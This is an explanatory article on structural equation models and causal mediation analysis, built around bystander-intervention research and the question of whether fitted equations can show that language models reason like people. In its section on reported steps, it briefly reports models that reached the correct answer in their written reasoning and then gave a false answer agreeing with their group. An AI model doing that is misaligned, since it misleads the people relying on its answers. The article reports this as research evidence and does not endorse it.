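# Structural equation models as a test of human-like reasoning in AI systems, and what they cannot identify in black-box models

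## Decision steps, path diagrams and black-box models

A structural equation model (SEM) is a set of equations, fitted to data, that specify which variables affect which. Psychologists use SEMs to test theories about how people reach a decision. They write the theory as a chain of steps, measure each step, usually with a questionnaire, and estimate how strongly each step depends on the one before it. Researchers now fit the same kind of equations to the answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and compare the results with those from people. A close match may suggest that the language model reasons as people do. The strength of that evidence depends on what the equations can identify about the decision process, and on whether the steps that a person or a language model reports are the steps that produced the decision.

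### The five steps of bystander intervention

One much-studied chain of decision steps concerns people who witness an emergency. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* traces it to *The Unresponsive Bystander*, a 1970 book by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. On their account, a bystander helps only if they notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, accept personal responsibility, know how to help, and then act.

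*Empowering bystanders*, a paper on academic bullying, lists obstacles to each step. A distracted person misses the event. The event looks harmless when other onlookers stay calm. In a group, each person can assume that someone else will take charge, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Someone who feels responsible may not know what to do, or may know but not act for fear of embarrassment or retaliation.

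The theory grew out of experiments, the best known of which is the one that Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, ran at New York University. Students sat alone in small rooms and discussed college life over an intercom. One of the voices, in fact a recording, then seemed to suffer a severe seizure. The experimenters varied how many other people each student believed to be listening. Of the students who thought that they alone could hear the victim, 85% went for help before the victim's microphone cut out. With one other supposed listener the figure was 62%, and with four it was 31%. (Newspaper stories about neighbors who ignored the murder of Kitty Genovese had prompted the work. *Bystander apathy* explains that those stories were inaccurate, but the experiments don't rest on them.)

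Darley and Latané controlled the number of bystanders and timed the response, but they did not control felt responsibility, the step that connects the two in their explanation. Later psychologists set out to measure it and the other four steps. Nickerson and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement of the bystander intervention model for bullying*, gave a questionnaire to 562 secondary school students and found that each step depended on the previous one, as the theory predicts.

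Jenkins, Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Applying the Bystander Intervention Model to Racial Microaggressions in College Students*, adapted that questionnaire to everyday racial slights. Participants aged 18 to 25 rated 26 statements from 1 ("really disagree") to 4 ("really agree"). One statement for the responsibility step was "I believe that my actions can help stop racial microaggressions", and one for the knowledge step was "I know what to do to get someone to stop engaging in racial microaggressions." For the last step, "act", participants rated statements about what they would do if they saw such an incident, so even this step relies on self-reports about a hypothetical case, as Jenkins and colleagues point out.

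The steps in the chain do not always predict one another in order. Karasavva and Mikami (2024), in *I'll Be There for You?*, showed 1,073 students a Twitter timeline with one cruel comment under a marriage proposal. They measured responsibility by asking how responsible and how motivated students would feel to act, and how important it would be to act personally. Noticing the comment predicted interpreting it as a problem, and interpretation predicted responsibility. But responsibility did not predict knowing what to do, and knowing what to do did not predict acting. Interpretation and responsibility each predicted acting directly. Students who had noticed the comment unprompted were, if anything, less inclined to intervene. Because human results differ between studies, anyone comparing a language model with "the human pattern" has to specify which pattern they mean.

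### Path diagrams and their equations

A path diagram shows each variable as a box or circle and each supposed effect as an arrow. The arrows left out matter as much as the ones drawn, since a missing arrow amounts to the assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another. The estimated strength of an arrow is its path coefficient. Jenkins and colleagues fitted the five-step chain separately to two groups and obtained these standardized coefficients:

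| Arrow | Students of color (336) | White students (191) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice → interpret | 0.789 | 0.846 |
| Interpret → accept responsibility | 0.660 | 0.807 |
| Accept responsibility → know how to help | 0.909 | 0.956 |
| Know how to help → act | 0.800 | 0.828 |

"Standardized" means the units are standard deviations. Among the students of color, a person one standard deviation higher on interpretation is expected to be 0.66 standard deviations higher on responsibility. This diagram has arrows only between neighboring steps, so the effect of noticing on acting is the product of all four coefficients, which is about 0.38 for the students of color and 0.54 for the white students.

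Most of the reasoning about such chains needs only three variables. Call the cause X, the outcome Y, and the variable through which X is supposed to act on Y the mediator, M. In the bystander case X could be the number of other people present, M a rating of felt responsibility and Y a rating of willingness to help. If each variable is measured from its average, a linear model has two equations:

M = aX + e1

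Y = c'X + bM + e2

The coefficient a is the effect of X on M, and b is the effect of M on Y when X stays the same. The terms e1 and e2 stand for everything else that moves M and Y. Putting the first equation into the second gives

Y = (c' + ab)X + (b·e1 + e2)

The total effect of X on Y is therefore c' + ab. The product ab is the indirect effect, which passes through M, and c' is the direct effect, which does not. As an invented example, suppose each extra bystander lowers felt responsibility by 0.5 points (a = −0.5), each point of responsibility raises willingness to help by 0.6 (b = 0.6), and each extra bystander also lowers willingness by 0.1 in some other way (c' = −0.1). The indirect effect is −0.3 and the total effect is −0.4, so three quarters of the effect passes through responsibility. The simple product assumes linear relationships, so a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone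 helped at all, generally needs a more complicated formula.

Direct effects appear in the bystander data. In *Individual and contextual level predictors of progression*, a study of 788 high school students, each step predicted the next, but the SEM fitted better with an extra arrow from responsibility straight to helping, bypassing the knowledge step. Qin, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging AI for Direct Bystander Intervention Against Cyberbullying*, divided 90 people on a mock social media site into those with and without a tool that turns a chosen emoji into a full reply. People with the tool intervened more often and felt more sure of how to help, and in the mediation analysis the tool's effect on intervening ran through skill and confidence. Felt responsibility did not rise significantly. If that analysis is right, the tool acted on the fourth step, knowing how to help, and had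 little effect on the third, taking responsibility. Reading ab as a causal effect requires assumptions that the equations do not supply, even when the experimenters control X, as they did here.

So far M has been a single number. Responsibility is not something a researcher can read off a dial, though, and any one questionnaire item captures it badly. Jenkins and colleagues therefore treated each of the five steps as a latent variable, a quantity inferred from several observed answers. An SEM of this sort has two parts. The measurement model connects each latent variable to its items:

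answer to item i = λi·F + error i

Here F is the latent variable, say acceptance of responsibility, and λi (the "loading") is how strongly item i reflects it. The structural model contains the arrows between the latent variables, whose coefficients are in the table. Separating the two models lets the researcher estimate how responsibility relates to knowledge without counting the noise in individual answers as part of either. That noise was considerable here. Internal consistency, a 0-to-1 index of how strongly the items for one step correlate with each other, was between 0.63 and 0.69 for the four steps with three items each. Karasavva and Mikami used a simpler method, averaging the items for each step and fitting the arrows to the averages, so measurement error stayed in their estimates.

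To fit an SEM, a program adjusts the coefficients until the correlations the equations imply are as close as possible to those in the data. A good fit means the data are compatible with the diagram, but diagrams with different arrows may fit just as well.

### What a black box leaves out

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. The network computes the probabilities through many layers of arithmetic. If a language model has anything like a step of accepting responsibility before it decides, that step must be somewhere in the intermediate values of that arithmetic.

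Black-box access means being able to send inputs and read outputs, but not to see or change the internal computation. Often, some outputs are unavailable too. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) uses the numerical scores behind each choice to measure how close a language model came to choosing otherwise, but leaves GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash out of that part of the analysis because the researchers could not get their scores. If a model's weights can be downloaded, a researcher can run it, record its intermediate values and alter them.

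A researcher with only black-box access to a language model has to ask it about the steps between the input and the decision. Suppose a prompt describes an emergency and asks how responsible the model would feel, from 1 to 5, and the model replies "4". That rating is a reported step, which is a decision step as a person or model states it. An internal step is a state inside the person or model that takes part in producing the decision. The two may agree, but this isn't guaranteed, because the model produces the rating the same way it produces any other token, as a likely continuation of the text so far.

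If the question about helping comes later in the same conversation, however, the 4 is part of the network's input and can influence the answer. The reported step is then a real cause of the decision, but it may not describe anything that would have happened if nobody had asked for it.

People have the same gap between report and process. When Darley and Latané asked their students afterwards, those in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had not affected their own behavior. The experiment showed that it had a large effect. Given a checklist of thoughts they might have had during the seizure, the students ticked very few, and Darley and Latané suspected that most had had few coherent thoughts to report. This matters for every comparison with language models because the human data usually consist of questionnaire answers too.

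Asking for longer explanations does not remove the difficulty. Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, and *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) compared this reasoning with the final answers across 22,500 interactions in which models worked in groups. Models frequently reached the correct derivation in the reasoning and then gave a false answer that agreed with the group. The paper treats the written reasoning as internal, but it is still text the model produced, and therefore a report, though a more detailed one than a rating. The mismatch does show that one piece of output can be a poor guide to what produced another.

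### Three meanings of "reasons like a human"

In its most modest sense, "human-like reasoning" means that a language model makes the same choices as people. This claim is the easiest to test, but it is weak. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) put agents built on language models through the seizure experiment. With four other bystanders present, the agents' response rates ranged from 31%, the same as the human rate in 1968, to 100%. A rate of 31% might come from something like diffusion of responsibility. It might also come from repeated descriptions of the experiment in the training text. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gives reason to suspect the training text. It ran seven classic psychology experiments on language models, and some of the effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment.

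Agreement with human results can also be uninformative for statistical reasons. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalyzed GPT-4's predictions of 156 treatment effects from survey experiments on people. GPT-4 came within a fifth of a standard deviation of the human result on 58 of them. A forecast of "no effect" would have passed the same test on 42 of those 58, so most of GPT-4's successes provided very little information. GPT-4 was not merely guessing, because it passed 16 comparisons that the "no effect" forecast failed, while an unresponsive forecaster would have passed one or two.

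Matching choices can come from different processes, even in theories about people. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) derives the bystander effect from individuals who weigh what they stand to gain and lose socially by stepping in, without a five-step chain.

A stronger claim is that the reported steps are related to each other as they are in people. For example, a language model's rating of responsibility would predict its rating of willingness to help as strongly as a person's does. An SEM fitted to questionnaire answers tests this claim, and the test is harder to pass. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 language models fill in workplace questionnaires using the profiles of real Lithuanian employees. The models' answers generally reproduced the direction of the human relationships, but they also showed significant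 indirect effects on four of seven mediation paths where the employees' answers showed none. In a follow-up audit, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), one of the better-scoring samples showed such effects on six of the seven.

The strongest claim is that the same internal process produces the decision in models and in people. Behavior alone can provide evidence against this. Sun and colleagues gave 12 language models a long series of choices between a standard and a premium product, and framed each purchase as either a treat or a practical errand. Every model chose the premium product more often when the purchase was a treat, as people do. According to the theory of human choice they were testing, people do this because the treat framing makes them care less about price and more about quality. Only 26% of the combinations of language model and framing showed both shifts. Sun and colleagues conclude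 that the mechanisms differ if the theory is right about people.

Evidence for a shared process is much harder to find. Suppose the five-step SEM, fitted to a language model's ratings, gave coefficients of 0.79, 0.66, 0.91 and 0.80, the same as for the students of color in the study by Jenkins and colleagues. That match would be remarkable, but it would uniquely identify the internal process only if no other process could have produced the same ratings. Nobody has observed the internal steps in the model or the students, so it remains open how far a match among reported steps supports the claim that the internal steps are the same.

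## What a good fit shows, and which rival diagrams fit equally well

A path diagram limits which patterns of correlation can turn up in the data. That makes it testable, but several different diagrams may set the same limits. Three variables are enough to show both points. Let X be how serious an event looks to a person, M how responsible the person feels and Y how willing the person is to help. Suppose a survey finds correlations of 0.5 between X and M, 0.4 between M and Y, and 0.2 between X and Y. (The numbers are invented.)

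### How a program fits a diagram

In 1921 the geneticist Sewall Wright published a rule for calculating the correlations a diagram implies. *Graphical Tools for Linear Structural Equation Modeling* (Chen and Pearl, 2015) explains the rule for standardized variables. The correlation between two variables is found by multiplying the coefficients along each route between them and adding up the products. A route can go with or against the arrows, but it does not count if it contains a collider, which is a variable where two arrowheads on the route meet.

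The chain X → M → Y has only one route from X to Y, so coefficients of 0.5 and 0.4 imply an X–Y correlation of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is exactly the observed value.

Real data rarely match so neatly. To find the closest fit, the program compares two covariance matrices, which are tables of every variable's variance and every pair's covariance (a correlation in the original units). One matrix, S, comes from the data. The other, Σ, follows from the diagram and its current coefficients. The usual method, maximum likelihood, adjusts the coefficients to minimize

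F = ln|Σ| − ln|S| + tr(SΣ⁻¹) − p

where p is the number of observed variables, the bars denote a determinant, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. F is zero when the two matrices are identical and grows as they diverge.

This works only if the data determine a unique value for each coefficient. Breckler (1990), in *Applications of Covariance Structure Modeling in Psychology*, illustrates the problem with algebra. The equation x + 3 = 5 has one solution, while a + b = 5 has infinitely many. A coefficient is identified if, like x, it has only one possible value. Surveying more people doesn't identify coefficients like a and b, and Breckler warns that programs often print plausible values for them anyway.

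A simple count identifies many of these cases. With p observed variables, there are p(p + 1)/2 distinct variances and covariances, so three variables give six. The chain has five unknowns: the coefficients a and b, the variance of X, and the variances of the two error terms. That leaves one extra known number, called a degree of freedom. It makes a test possible because the program can estimate a and b without using the X–Y covariance, so the value the chain implies for that covariance may be wrong.

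Adding a direct path from X to Y, with coefficient c', gives the diagram six unknowns for six known numbers, so it fits perfectly whatever the data. If the X–Y correlation had been 0.7 or −0.3, c' would have changed to match it. Statisticians call such a diagram saturated, and its perfect fit is no evidence for it. A seventh unknown, such as the influence of an unmeasured common cause of M and Y, would leave some coefficients unidentified, because six known numbers cannot determine seven unknowns. Some coefficients may be unidentified even when there are as many known numbers as unknowns.

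The five-step bystander chain is easier to test. With one score per step, the data provide 15 variances and covariances to estimate 9 unknowns, which leaves six degrees of freedom, one for each pair of steps that no arrow connects.

### Chi-square, CFI and RMSEA

The chi-square statistic is the minimized F multiplied by N − 1, where N is the number of respondents. It tests the hypothesis that the diagram's implied matrix is exactly right for the whole population. Researchers using an SEM hope to keep this hypothesis, whereas they usually hope to reject the one a statistical test starts from. *An overview of structural equation modeling* lists this reversal among the main difficulties of the method.

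A bad diagram is therefore harder to reject with a small sample. In the diagram X → M ← Y, the seriousness of the event and the willingness to help both cause felt responsibility. The only route between X and Y runs through a collider, so the implied correlation is zero, but the correlation in the survey was 0.2. Here F is −ln(1 − 0.2²), about 0.041. With 200 respondents, chi-square is 8.1, which is above the 5% threshold of 3.84 for one degree of freedom, so a researcher would reject the diagram. With 50 respondents and the same correlations, chi-square is 2.0, which is too low to reject it.

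Very large samples have the opposite problem, because even a trivial mismatch becomes significant. Researchers therefore also report indices of approximate fit, of which two are especially common:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

Here df is the degrees of freedom, and the subscript 0 marks a baseline diagram in which all the variables are uncorrelated. If chi-square is below df, the difference counts as zero. RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) measures misfit per degree of freedom, so lower is better. CFI (comparative fit index) is roughly the share of the baseline's misfit that the diagram removes, so 1 is best.

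RMSEA can get worse when an added arrow barely lowers chi-square. In *Utility judgments, risk concerns, and generative AI use intention*, a 2026 survey of 504 students, adding a direct path from perceived ease of use to the intention to use AI lowered chi-square only from 38.23 to 37.03. Because the path also used up one of nine degrees of freedom, RMSEA worsened from 0.080 to 0.085.

Fit indices can give conflicting results for the same diagram. *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Volition* fitted one mediation diagram in Germany, New Zealand and Bangladesh, using customary limits of about 0.06 or less for RMSEA and 0.90 or more for CFI. The diagram's RMSEA of 0.057 passes, but its CFI of 0.729 clearly fails, and the chi-square test also rejected it. The collider diagram above, with 200 respondents, passes on CFI (0.92) but fails on RMSEA (0.19). Fixed limits are questionable in any case, and *Evaluating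 Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis* describes a method that adjusts them to the sample size and degrees of freedom.

*Shame for disrespecting evidence*, a defense of strict SEM testing, stresses that the amount of misfit is an unreliable guide to how wrong a diagram is. An arrow pointing the wrong way is a serious causal error, but it may produce no misfit at all, so no choice of fit limits can reliably catch it.

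### Diagrams that no correlation can separate

Two other diagrams fit the invented survey as well as the chain does:

| Diagram | Implied X–Y correlation | Fit to the observed 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| X → M → Y | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | exact |
| X ← M ← Y | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | exact |
| X ← M → Y | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | exact |
| X → M ← Y | 0 | rejected with 200 respondents |

Both rival diagrams are somewhat plausible. In the reversed chain, being willing to help makes people feel responsible, and feeling responsible makes them see the event as more serious. In the third diagram, a strong sense of responsibility makes people take events more seriously and help more readily.

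*Equivalent Models in Covariance Structure Analysis* (Luijben, 1991) defines equivalent models as those that reproduce the same set of covariance matrices. Such models therefore fit any data set equally well, with the same chi-square, CFI and RMSEA.

Verma and Pearl published a theorem in 1990 that makes equivalence easy to check for diagrams without feedback loops or hidden common causes. As *Causality on Cross-Sectional Data* (2015) states it, two diagrams are equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same "v-structures", which are colliders whose two causes have no link between them. The first three diagrams in the table all link X to M and M to Y and contain no collider. The fourth has the same links but a v-structure at M, so the data can count against it.

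In the bystander chain, any of the five steps can be the starting point, with arrows running outward from it, without creating a v-structure. By the theorem, the five resulting diagrams fit equally well, including one in which willingness to act comes first and noticing comes last. The standardized coefficients also stay the same, because in a chain of this kind each one is the correlation between the two steps it joins. The four coefficients that Jenkins and colleagues found for students of color would therefore describe the reversed chain just as well. Treating the steps as latent variables doesn't remove the ambiguity, as *Data-Driven Learning of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Gaussian Linear Structural Equation Models* (2026) shows. If a language model's ratings gave the same four coefficients, people could still be following one of the five diagrams and the language model another.

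When relationships are linear and the errors are normally distributed, covariances carry all the information about direction. If the relationships are linear but the errors are not normal, some methods can recover the direction of an arrow. They rely on the error being independent of the cause in the correct direction, whereas in the wrong direction the leftover error still depends on the supposed cause, even though the two are uncorrelated. Ratings from 1 to 4 suit these methods poorly, because the possible size of an error depends on how close the answer is to the end of the scale.

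### Reversing the arrows

Adding a direct path between X and Y links every pair of variables, so no v-structure is possible and all six orderings of X, M and Y fit perfectly. Even the rejected collider diagram fits once an arrow joins X and Y.

Researchers sometimes try to choose between orderings by comparing coefficients. They fit X → M → Y with a direct path, swap M and Y, and prefer the version with the larger or more significant indirect effect. Peer reviewers ask for this too, according to Cintron and Thoemmes (2026), in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models’ Markov Equivalence Class*. They show why it fails with an example based closely on one that Thoemmes published in 2015. In the true diagram, X affects M weakly (0.10), M affects Y moderately (0.40), and X has a strong direct effect on Y (0.70). The true indirect effect is therefore only 0.04. Fitting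 the wrong diagram, with the arrow between M and Y reversed, to the same correlations gives:

| | True diagram (M → Y) | Wrong diagram (Y → M) |
|---|---|---|
| X to the middle variable | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Middle variable to the last | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Direct effect of X | 0.70 | −0.55 |
| Indirect effect | 0.04 | 0.65 |

Anyone who chose the diagram with the larger indirect effect would choose the wrong one. Each coefficient estimates how strong an arrow is if the diagram is right, so its size can't show whether the diagram is right.

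In the invented survey, the same swap gives a less dramatic result. The original order has an indirect effect of 0.2 and a direct effect of zero. With M and Y swapped, the indirect effect is about 0.06 and the direct effect of X on M is about 0.44. There is a reasonable argument for the original order, because under the swapped one, three nonzero effects would have to balance exactly to make the X–Y correlation equal 0.5 × 0.4. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes the standard assumption, known as faithfulness, that such coincidences do not occur. This assumption favors the three diagrams without a direct path but does not distinguish among them. It is also hard to apply to a real sample. With 200 respondents, the correlation between X and Y after allowing for M has a margin of error of about ±0.14, so a small direct effect could easily exist.

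### What randomizing X removes

Suppose the researchers now control X by randomly assigning each respondent a description of either a more serious event or a milder one. Nothing about the respondents can affect which description they get, which rules out every diagram with an arrow into X. Of the three diagrams that fitted exactly, only X → M → Y remains.

That is a strong result, but it depends on the absence of a direct path. If X may also affect Y directly, randomization leaves M → Y, Y → M, and a diagram in which M and Y are correlated only because of an unmeasured common cause. Cintron and Thoemmes counted how many identified diagrams remain under various assumptions when all three variables have links:

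| Assumption | Identified diagrams left |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| X comes before M | 17 |
| X comes before M and Y | 12 |
| X comes before M, and M before Y | 8 |
| No unmeasured common causes | 6 |
| X is randomized | 3 |
| X is randomized and M comes before Y | 2 |
| Full time order and no unmeasured common causes | 1 |

Including diagrams whose coefficients the data cannot fix, the starting total is 109, and randomizing X cuts it to five.

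A study's design affects how many rival diagrams can be ruled out. Shuman and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people to read about different kinds of protest, then asked how constructively disruptive the protest was and whether they supported concessions. Cintron and Thoemmes find it fairly plausible that the judgment of disruption came before support for concessions, an ordering that leaves three of the 109 diagrams. Still, both answers came from a single questionnaire, and a general dislike of the protesters could have influenced both.

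Ruisch and colleagues (2021) measured the density of taste papillae on people's tongues, their sensitivity to disgust and their political conservatism. Tongue anatomy looks like a safe starting point for a causal chain, but genes account for only about 40% of the variation in papilla density. Drinking and smoking affect it too, and those habits may be related to politics. Cintron and Thoemmes conclude that none of the 109 diagrams can be ruled out. (Ruisch and colleagues had themselves warned against a causal reading.)

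In Qin and colleagues' experiment on cyberbullying, the experimenters controlled the tool that drafts replies but not people's confidence. The tool may have made people more confident, which led them to intervene, or it may have led them to intervene, which made them more confident. A mediation diagram with a direct path would fit in either case.

### How often researchers consider the rivals

MacCallum, Wegener and colleagues (1993), in *The Problem of Equivalent Models in Applications of Covariance Structure Analysis*, examined 53 published applications. Equivalent models routinely existed, often in large numbers, and researchers almost always ignored them. In the three applications the paper examined closely, the equivalent models were often plausible explanations.

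Breckler had found much the same in 72 articles from four journals of personality and social psychology. Only one named a specific equivalent model, while 29 used wording that implied established causal relations. In one of the 72, Bagozzi and Burnkrant had proposed that feelings and beliefs about something both drive behavior toward it. Breckler counted at least 26 diagrams equivalent to theirs. One of them runs from behavior to feelings and beliefs, as predicted by self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes from what they have done.

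Diagrams that are not strictly equivalent can still fit the data almost equally well. Fredricks and Dossett modeled class attendance with an arrow from students' intentions to their behavior. Breckler swapped intentions and attitudes in the diagram, so that intentions no longer affected attendance directly. Chi-square rose from 55.6 to 56.3, with 36 degrees of freedom both times.

Some good fits in the literature also came from changing the diagram after seeing the data. Of the 28 articles that reported such changes, 23 seem to have based them on the data alone, and only two checked the new diagram on other data. One team added 37 correlations between measurement errors before its diagram passed the chi-square test. A fit obtained this way is much weaker evidence than one predicted in advance.

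*Unwarranted inferences from statistical mediation tests* (Fiedler and Harris, 2018) looked at articles from 2015 and found that, despite these warnings, researchers still treated one significant mediation test as proof that they had found the true mediator.

### Testing a theory and discovering one

Defenders of SEM reply that the method was never meant to discover causes. In *Eight Myths About Causality and Structural Equation Models*, Bollen and Pearl (2012) describe it as an inference engine that takes causal assumptions and data and produces estimates of the effects and a test of what the assumptions imply about the data. Wright had answered a critic similarly in the 1920s, calling it "preposterous" to think that path coefficients offered a general formula for deducing causal relations.

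Bollen and Pearl also explain that the test bears on the arrows a diagram leaves out. Leaving out an arrow is a strong assumption because it sets a coefficient to exactly zero, while drawing one is a weak assumption because its coefficient can take almost any value. A bad fit casts doubt on the strong assumptions. A good fit does not prove them, but it makes them more credible, and more so if it recurs in new data.

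The statistician David Freedman objected in 1987 that path analysis does not test any major part of a causal theory. Bollen and Pearl answer that SEM tests everything about the theory that the data can test, and that researchers can see in advance when a diagram implies nothing testable. The bystander studies partly support them. For example, the extra arrow that improved the fit in *Individual and contextual level predictors of progression* was a real finding about the theory.

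But Freedman's complaint still applies to the simplest mediation diagram with a direct path, because it has no missing arrows to test. Bollen and Pearl accept that conclusions from such diagrams rest entirely on how plausible the assumptions are. They also concede that equivalent models can leave some conclusions "at the mercy of scientific judgment".

Bollen and Pearl also argue that researchers pay too much attention to overall fit and too little to local tests, which check one implication at a time. Rohrer, Hünermund and colleagues (2022), in *That's a Lot to Process! Pitfalls of Popular Path Models*, likewise recommend checking whether variables that should be unrelated when others are held constant are in fact unrelated. In the five-step chain, for example, interpretation should no longer predict acting among people who feel equally responsible, but among Karasavva and Mikami's students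 it still did. A local test can show where a diagram is wrong, but equivalent diagrams all pass or fail it together. To choose among equivalents, Bollen and Pearl suggest comparing how the diagrams perform under experimental conditions.

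## When a mediation effect is a causal effect

Even if every arrow points the right way, the product ab may not equal the effect of X on Y through M. Suppose X is randomly assigned and M comes before Y. Something else about the respondents may still raise or lower M and Y together, and a regression will include that association in b. To work out how much of ab is causal, we need a definition of the indirect effect that doesn't depend on the regression used to estimate it.

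### From regression steps to counterfactuals

Much of the mediation analysis in psychology follows a procedure that Reuben Baron and David Kenny published in 1986. Their article had more than 17,000 citations on Google Scholar by the time Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, examined the assumptions behind it. The procedure fits the two mediation equations, M = aX + e1 and Y = c'X + bM + e2, along with a third regression that leaves M out:

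Y = cX + e0

If c, a and b all differ significantly from zero, the researcher concludes that M is a mediator and takes ab as the size of the mediation effect.

The invented survey of 200 people passes easily. The correlations are 0.5 between the seriousness of the event (X) and felt responsibility (M), 0.4 between responsibility and willingness to help (Y), and 0.2 between seriousness and willingness. These give c = 0.2, a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, all significant, and c' = 0. Psychologists call this full mediation because the estimated direct effect of X on Y is zero once M is controlled for.

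Imai and colleagues point out that the test of the total effect, c, is unnecessary. If ab were 0.2 and c' were −0.2, X would affect Y through M but have no total effect, because the two would cancel. Meule (2019) complains in *Contemporary Understanding of Mediation Testing* that outdated ideas about mediation testing are still very common among researchers.

Even without the unnecessary test, the indirect effect still has no definition of its own. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland took up the problem in 1992. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) illustrates their question with smokers who quit: how much of the reduction in heart attacks occurs without any change in blood pressure? Their answer, the "pure direct effect", compares a person's outcome if they keep smoking with their outcome if they quit but keep the blood pressure they would have had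 as a smoker. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) adopts the same definition under the name "natural direct effect" and also defines a natural indirect effect.

For the bystander example, let x be a description of a mild event and x' a description of a serious one. M(x) is how responsible a given person would feel after reading the mild description, and M(x') is how responsible the same person would feel after reading the serious one. Y(x, m) is how willing that person would be to help after reading description x, if their felt responsibility were m. With E standing for the average over everyone, the definitions are:

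Natural indirect effect = E[Y(x, M(x'))] − E[Y(x, M(x))]

Natural direct effect = E[Y(x', M(x))] − E[Y(x, M(x))]

The natural indirect effect is how much average willingness to help would change if everyone still read the mild description, but each person felt as responsible as the serious description would have made them feel.

In a linear model with M = aX + e1 and Y = c'X + bM + e2, the mediation effect is the product of a and b. Changing M from M(x) to M(x') while X stays at x changes Y by b[M(x') − M(x)], which equals ab(x' − x), or ab for a one-unit change in X. This is a causal effect only if the equations describe what would happen if someone changed X or M, and a fitted regression only describes how the variables are associated in the data.

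No single person can reveal both terms of the indirect effect. Someone who reads the mild description shows M(x) and Y(x, M(x)), and someone who reads the serious one shows M(x') and Y(x', M(x')). Neither shows Y(x, M(x')), which combines the mild description with the rating given after the serious one. Pearl, following Robins and Greenland, notes that measuring it would mean testing the same people under both conditions, which is rarely feasible because the first test changes the person who takes the second. Researchers can run a language model afresh on each description and so obtain both M(x) and M(x'). But they still have to intervene on M, by putting the second rating into the first conversation, to see Y(x, M(x')).

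The direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the drug does not cure the patient without aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, the natural indirect effect is also zero. Yet the drug cures the patient, because taking it leads to taking aspirin too. Imai and colleagues allow for such interactions by defining the indirect effect twice, once with X held at x (no drug) and once with X held at x' (drug). For this patient the first is zero and the second is the whole cure, so there is no single answer to what percentage of the effect aspirin mediates.

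Pearl also discusses a simpler quantity, the controlled direct effect, which is the effect of X when M is set to the same value for everyone. An experiment that sets both X and M can measure it. There is no controlled indirect effect, because isolating one would require blocking the direct arrow from X to the outcome, and holding a variable constant blocks only the paths that run through it.

The natural effects are still the usual starting point. *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) reviews them before turning to counterfactuals in which the background conditions differ and no one intervenes on X.

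### Sequential ignorability

Since nobody can observe Y(x, M(x')), researchers estimate it from other people. They look at those who read the mild description but happened to feel as responsible as readers of the serious one. For each level m of responsibility, they take the average willingness among readers of the mild description, and then weight these averages by how much more common each level is after the serious description:

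Σ E[Y | x, m] × {P(m | x') − P(m | x)}

The sum runs over all levels of m. For this to equal the natural indirect effect, the people being compared must be interchangeable in the relevant respects. Imai and colleagues call their version of this assumption sequential ignorability. If C stands for characteristics that the researchers measured before X, it has two parts:

{Y(x', m), M(x)} ⊥ X | C

Y(x', m) ⊥ M(x) | X = x, C

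The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar means "among people with the same". Both lines must hold for every combination of x, x' and m. The first line, the condition on X, requires that people who get the mild description and people who get the serious one would have responded the same way, on average, had they received the same description. The second line, the condition on M, requires that felt responsibility is as good as random among people with the same description and the same C. Those who feel more responsible cannot be people who would have been more willing to help anyway. Every level of M must also have some chance of occurring in every group, so that there are people to compare. Imai and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, ab in the linear model is the natural indirect effect.

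Randomizing X satisfies the condition on X, because a coin toss is unrelated to anyone's character or circumstances, but randomizing X doesn't satisfy the condition on M. Suppose that conscientious people feel more responsible and are also more willing to help, for reasons unrelated to feeling responsible. A coin toss will put similar numbers of them in each group, but within each group they will still have higher ratings of both responsibility and willingness than other people.

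In *Semiparametric Theory for Causal Mediation Analysis*, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser (2012) go further, warning that no experiment can enforce the condition on M, even by randomization. Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011) make a similar point about randomizing both X and M in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*. An invented example shows the difficulty. In half the population, the serious description raises responsibility by one point, but responsibility doesn't affect willingness to help. In the other half, each point of responsibility raises willingness by one point, but the description doesn't affect responsibility. Randomizing X would show an average effect of 0.5 on M, and randomizing M would show an average effect of 0.5 on Y. The product of these two effects is 0.25, although X doesn't affect anyone through M.

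Another problem arises when X affects a common cause of M and Y. A serious description may distress its readers, and distress may make them both feel more responsible and want to help. If the researchers ignore distress, b will include its influence. Measuring distress isn't enough to solve the problem. In Y(x, M(x')), distress affects responsibility at the level the serious description would produce, but affects willingness at the level the mild one would produce. The indirect effect can therefore depend on how the two levels are related within a person, and no one ever shows both. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser cite a 2005 proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that data on such a variable cannot identify the natural effects without further assumptions.

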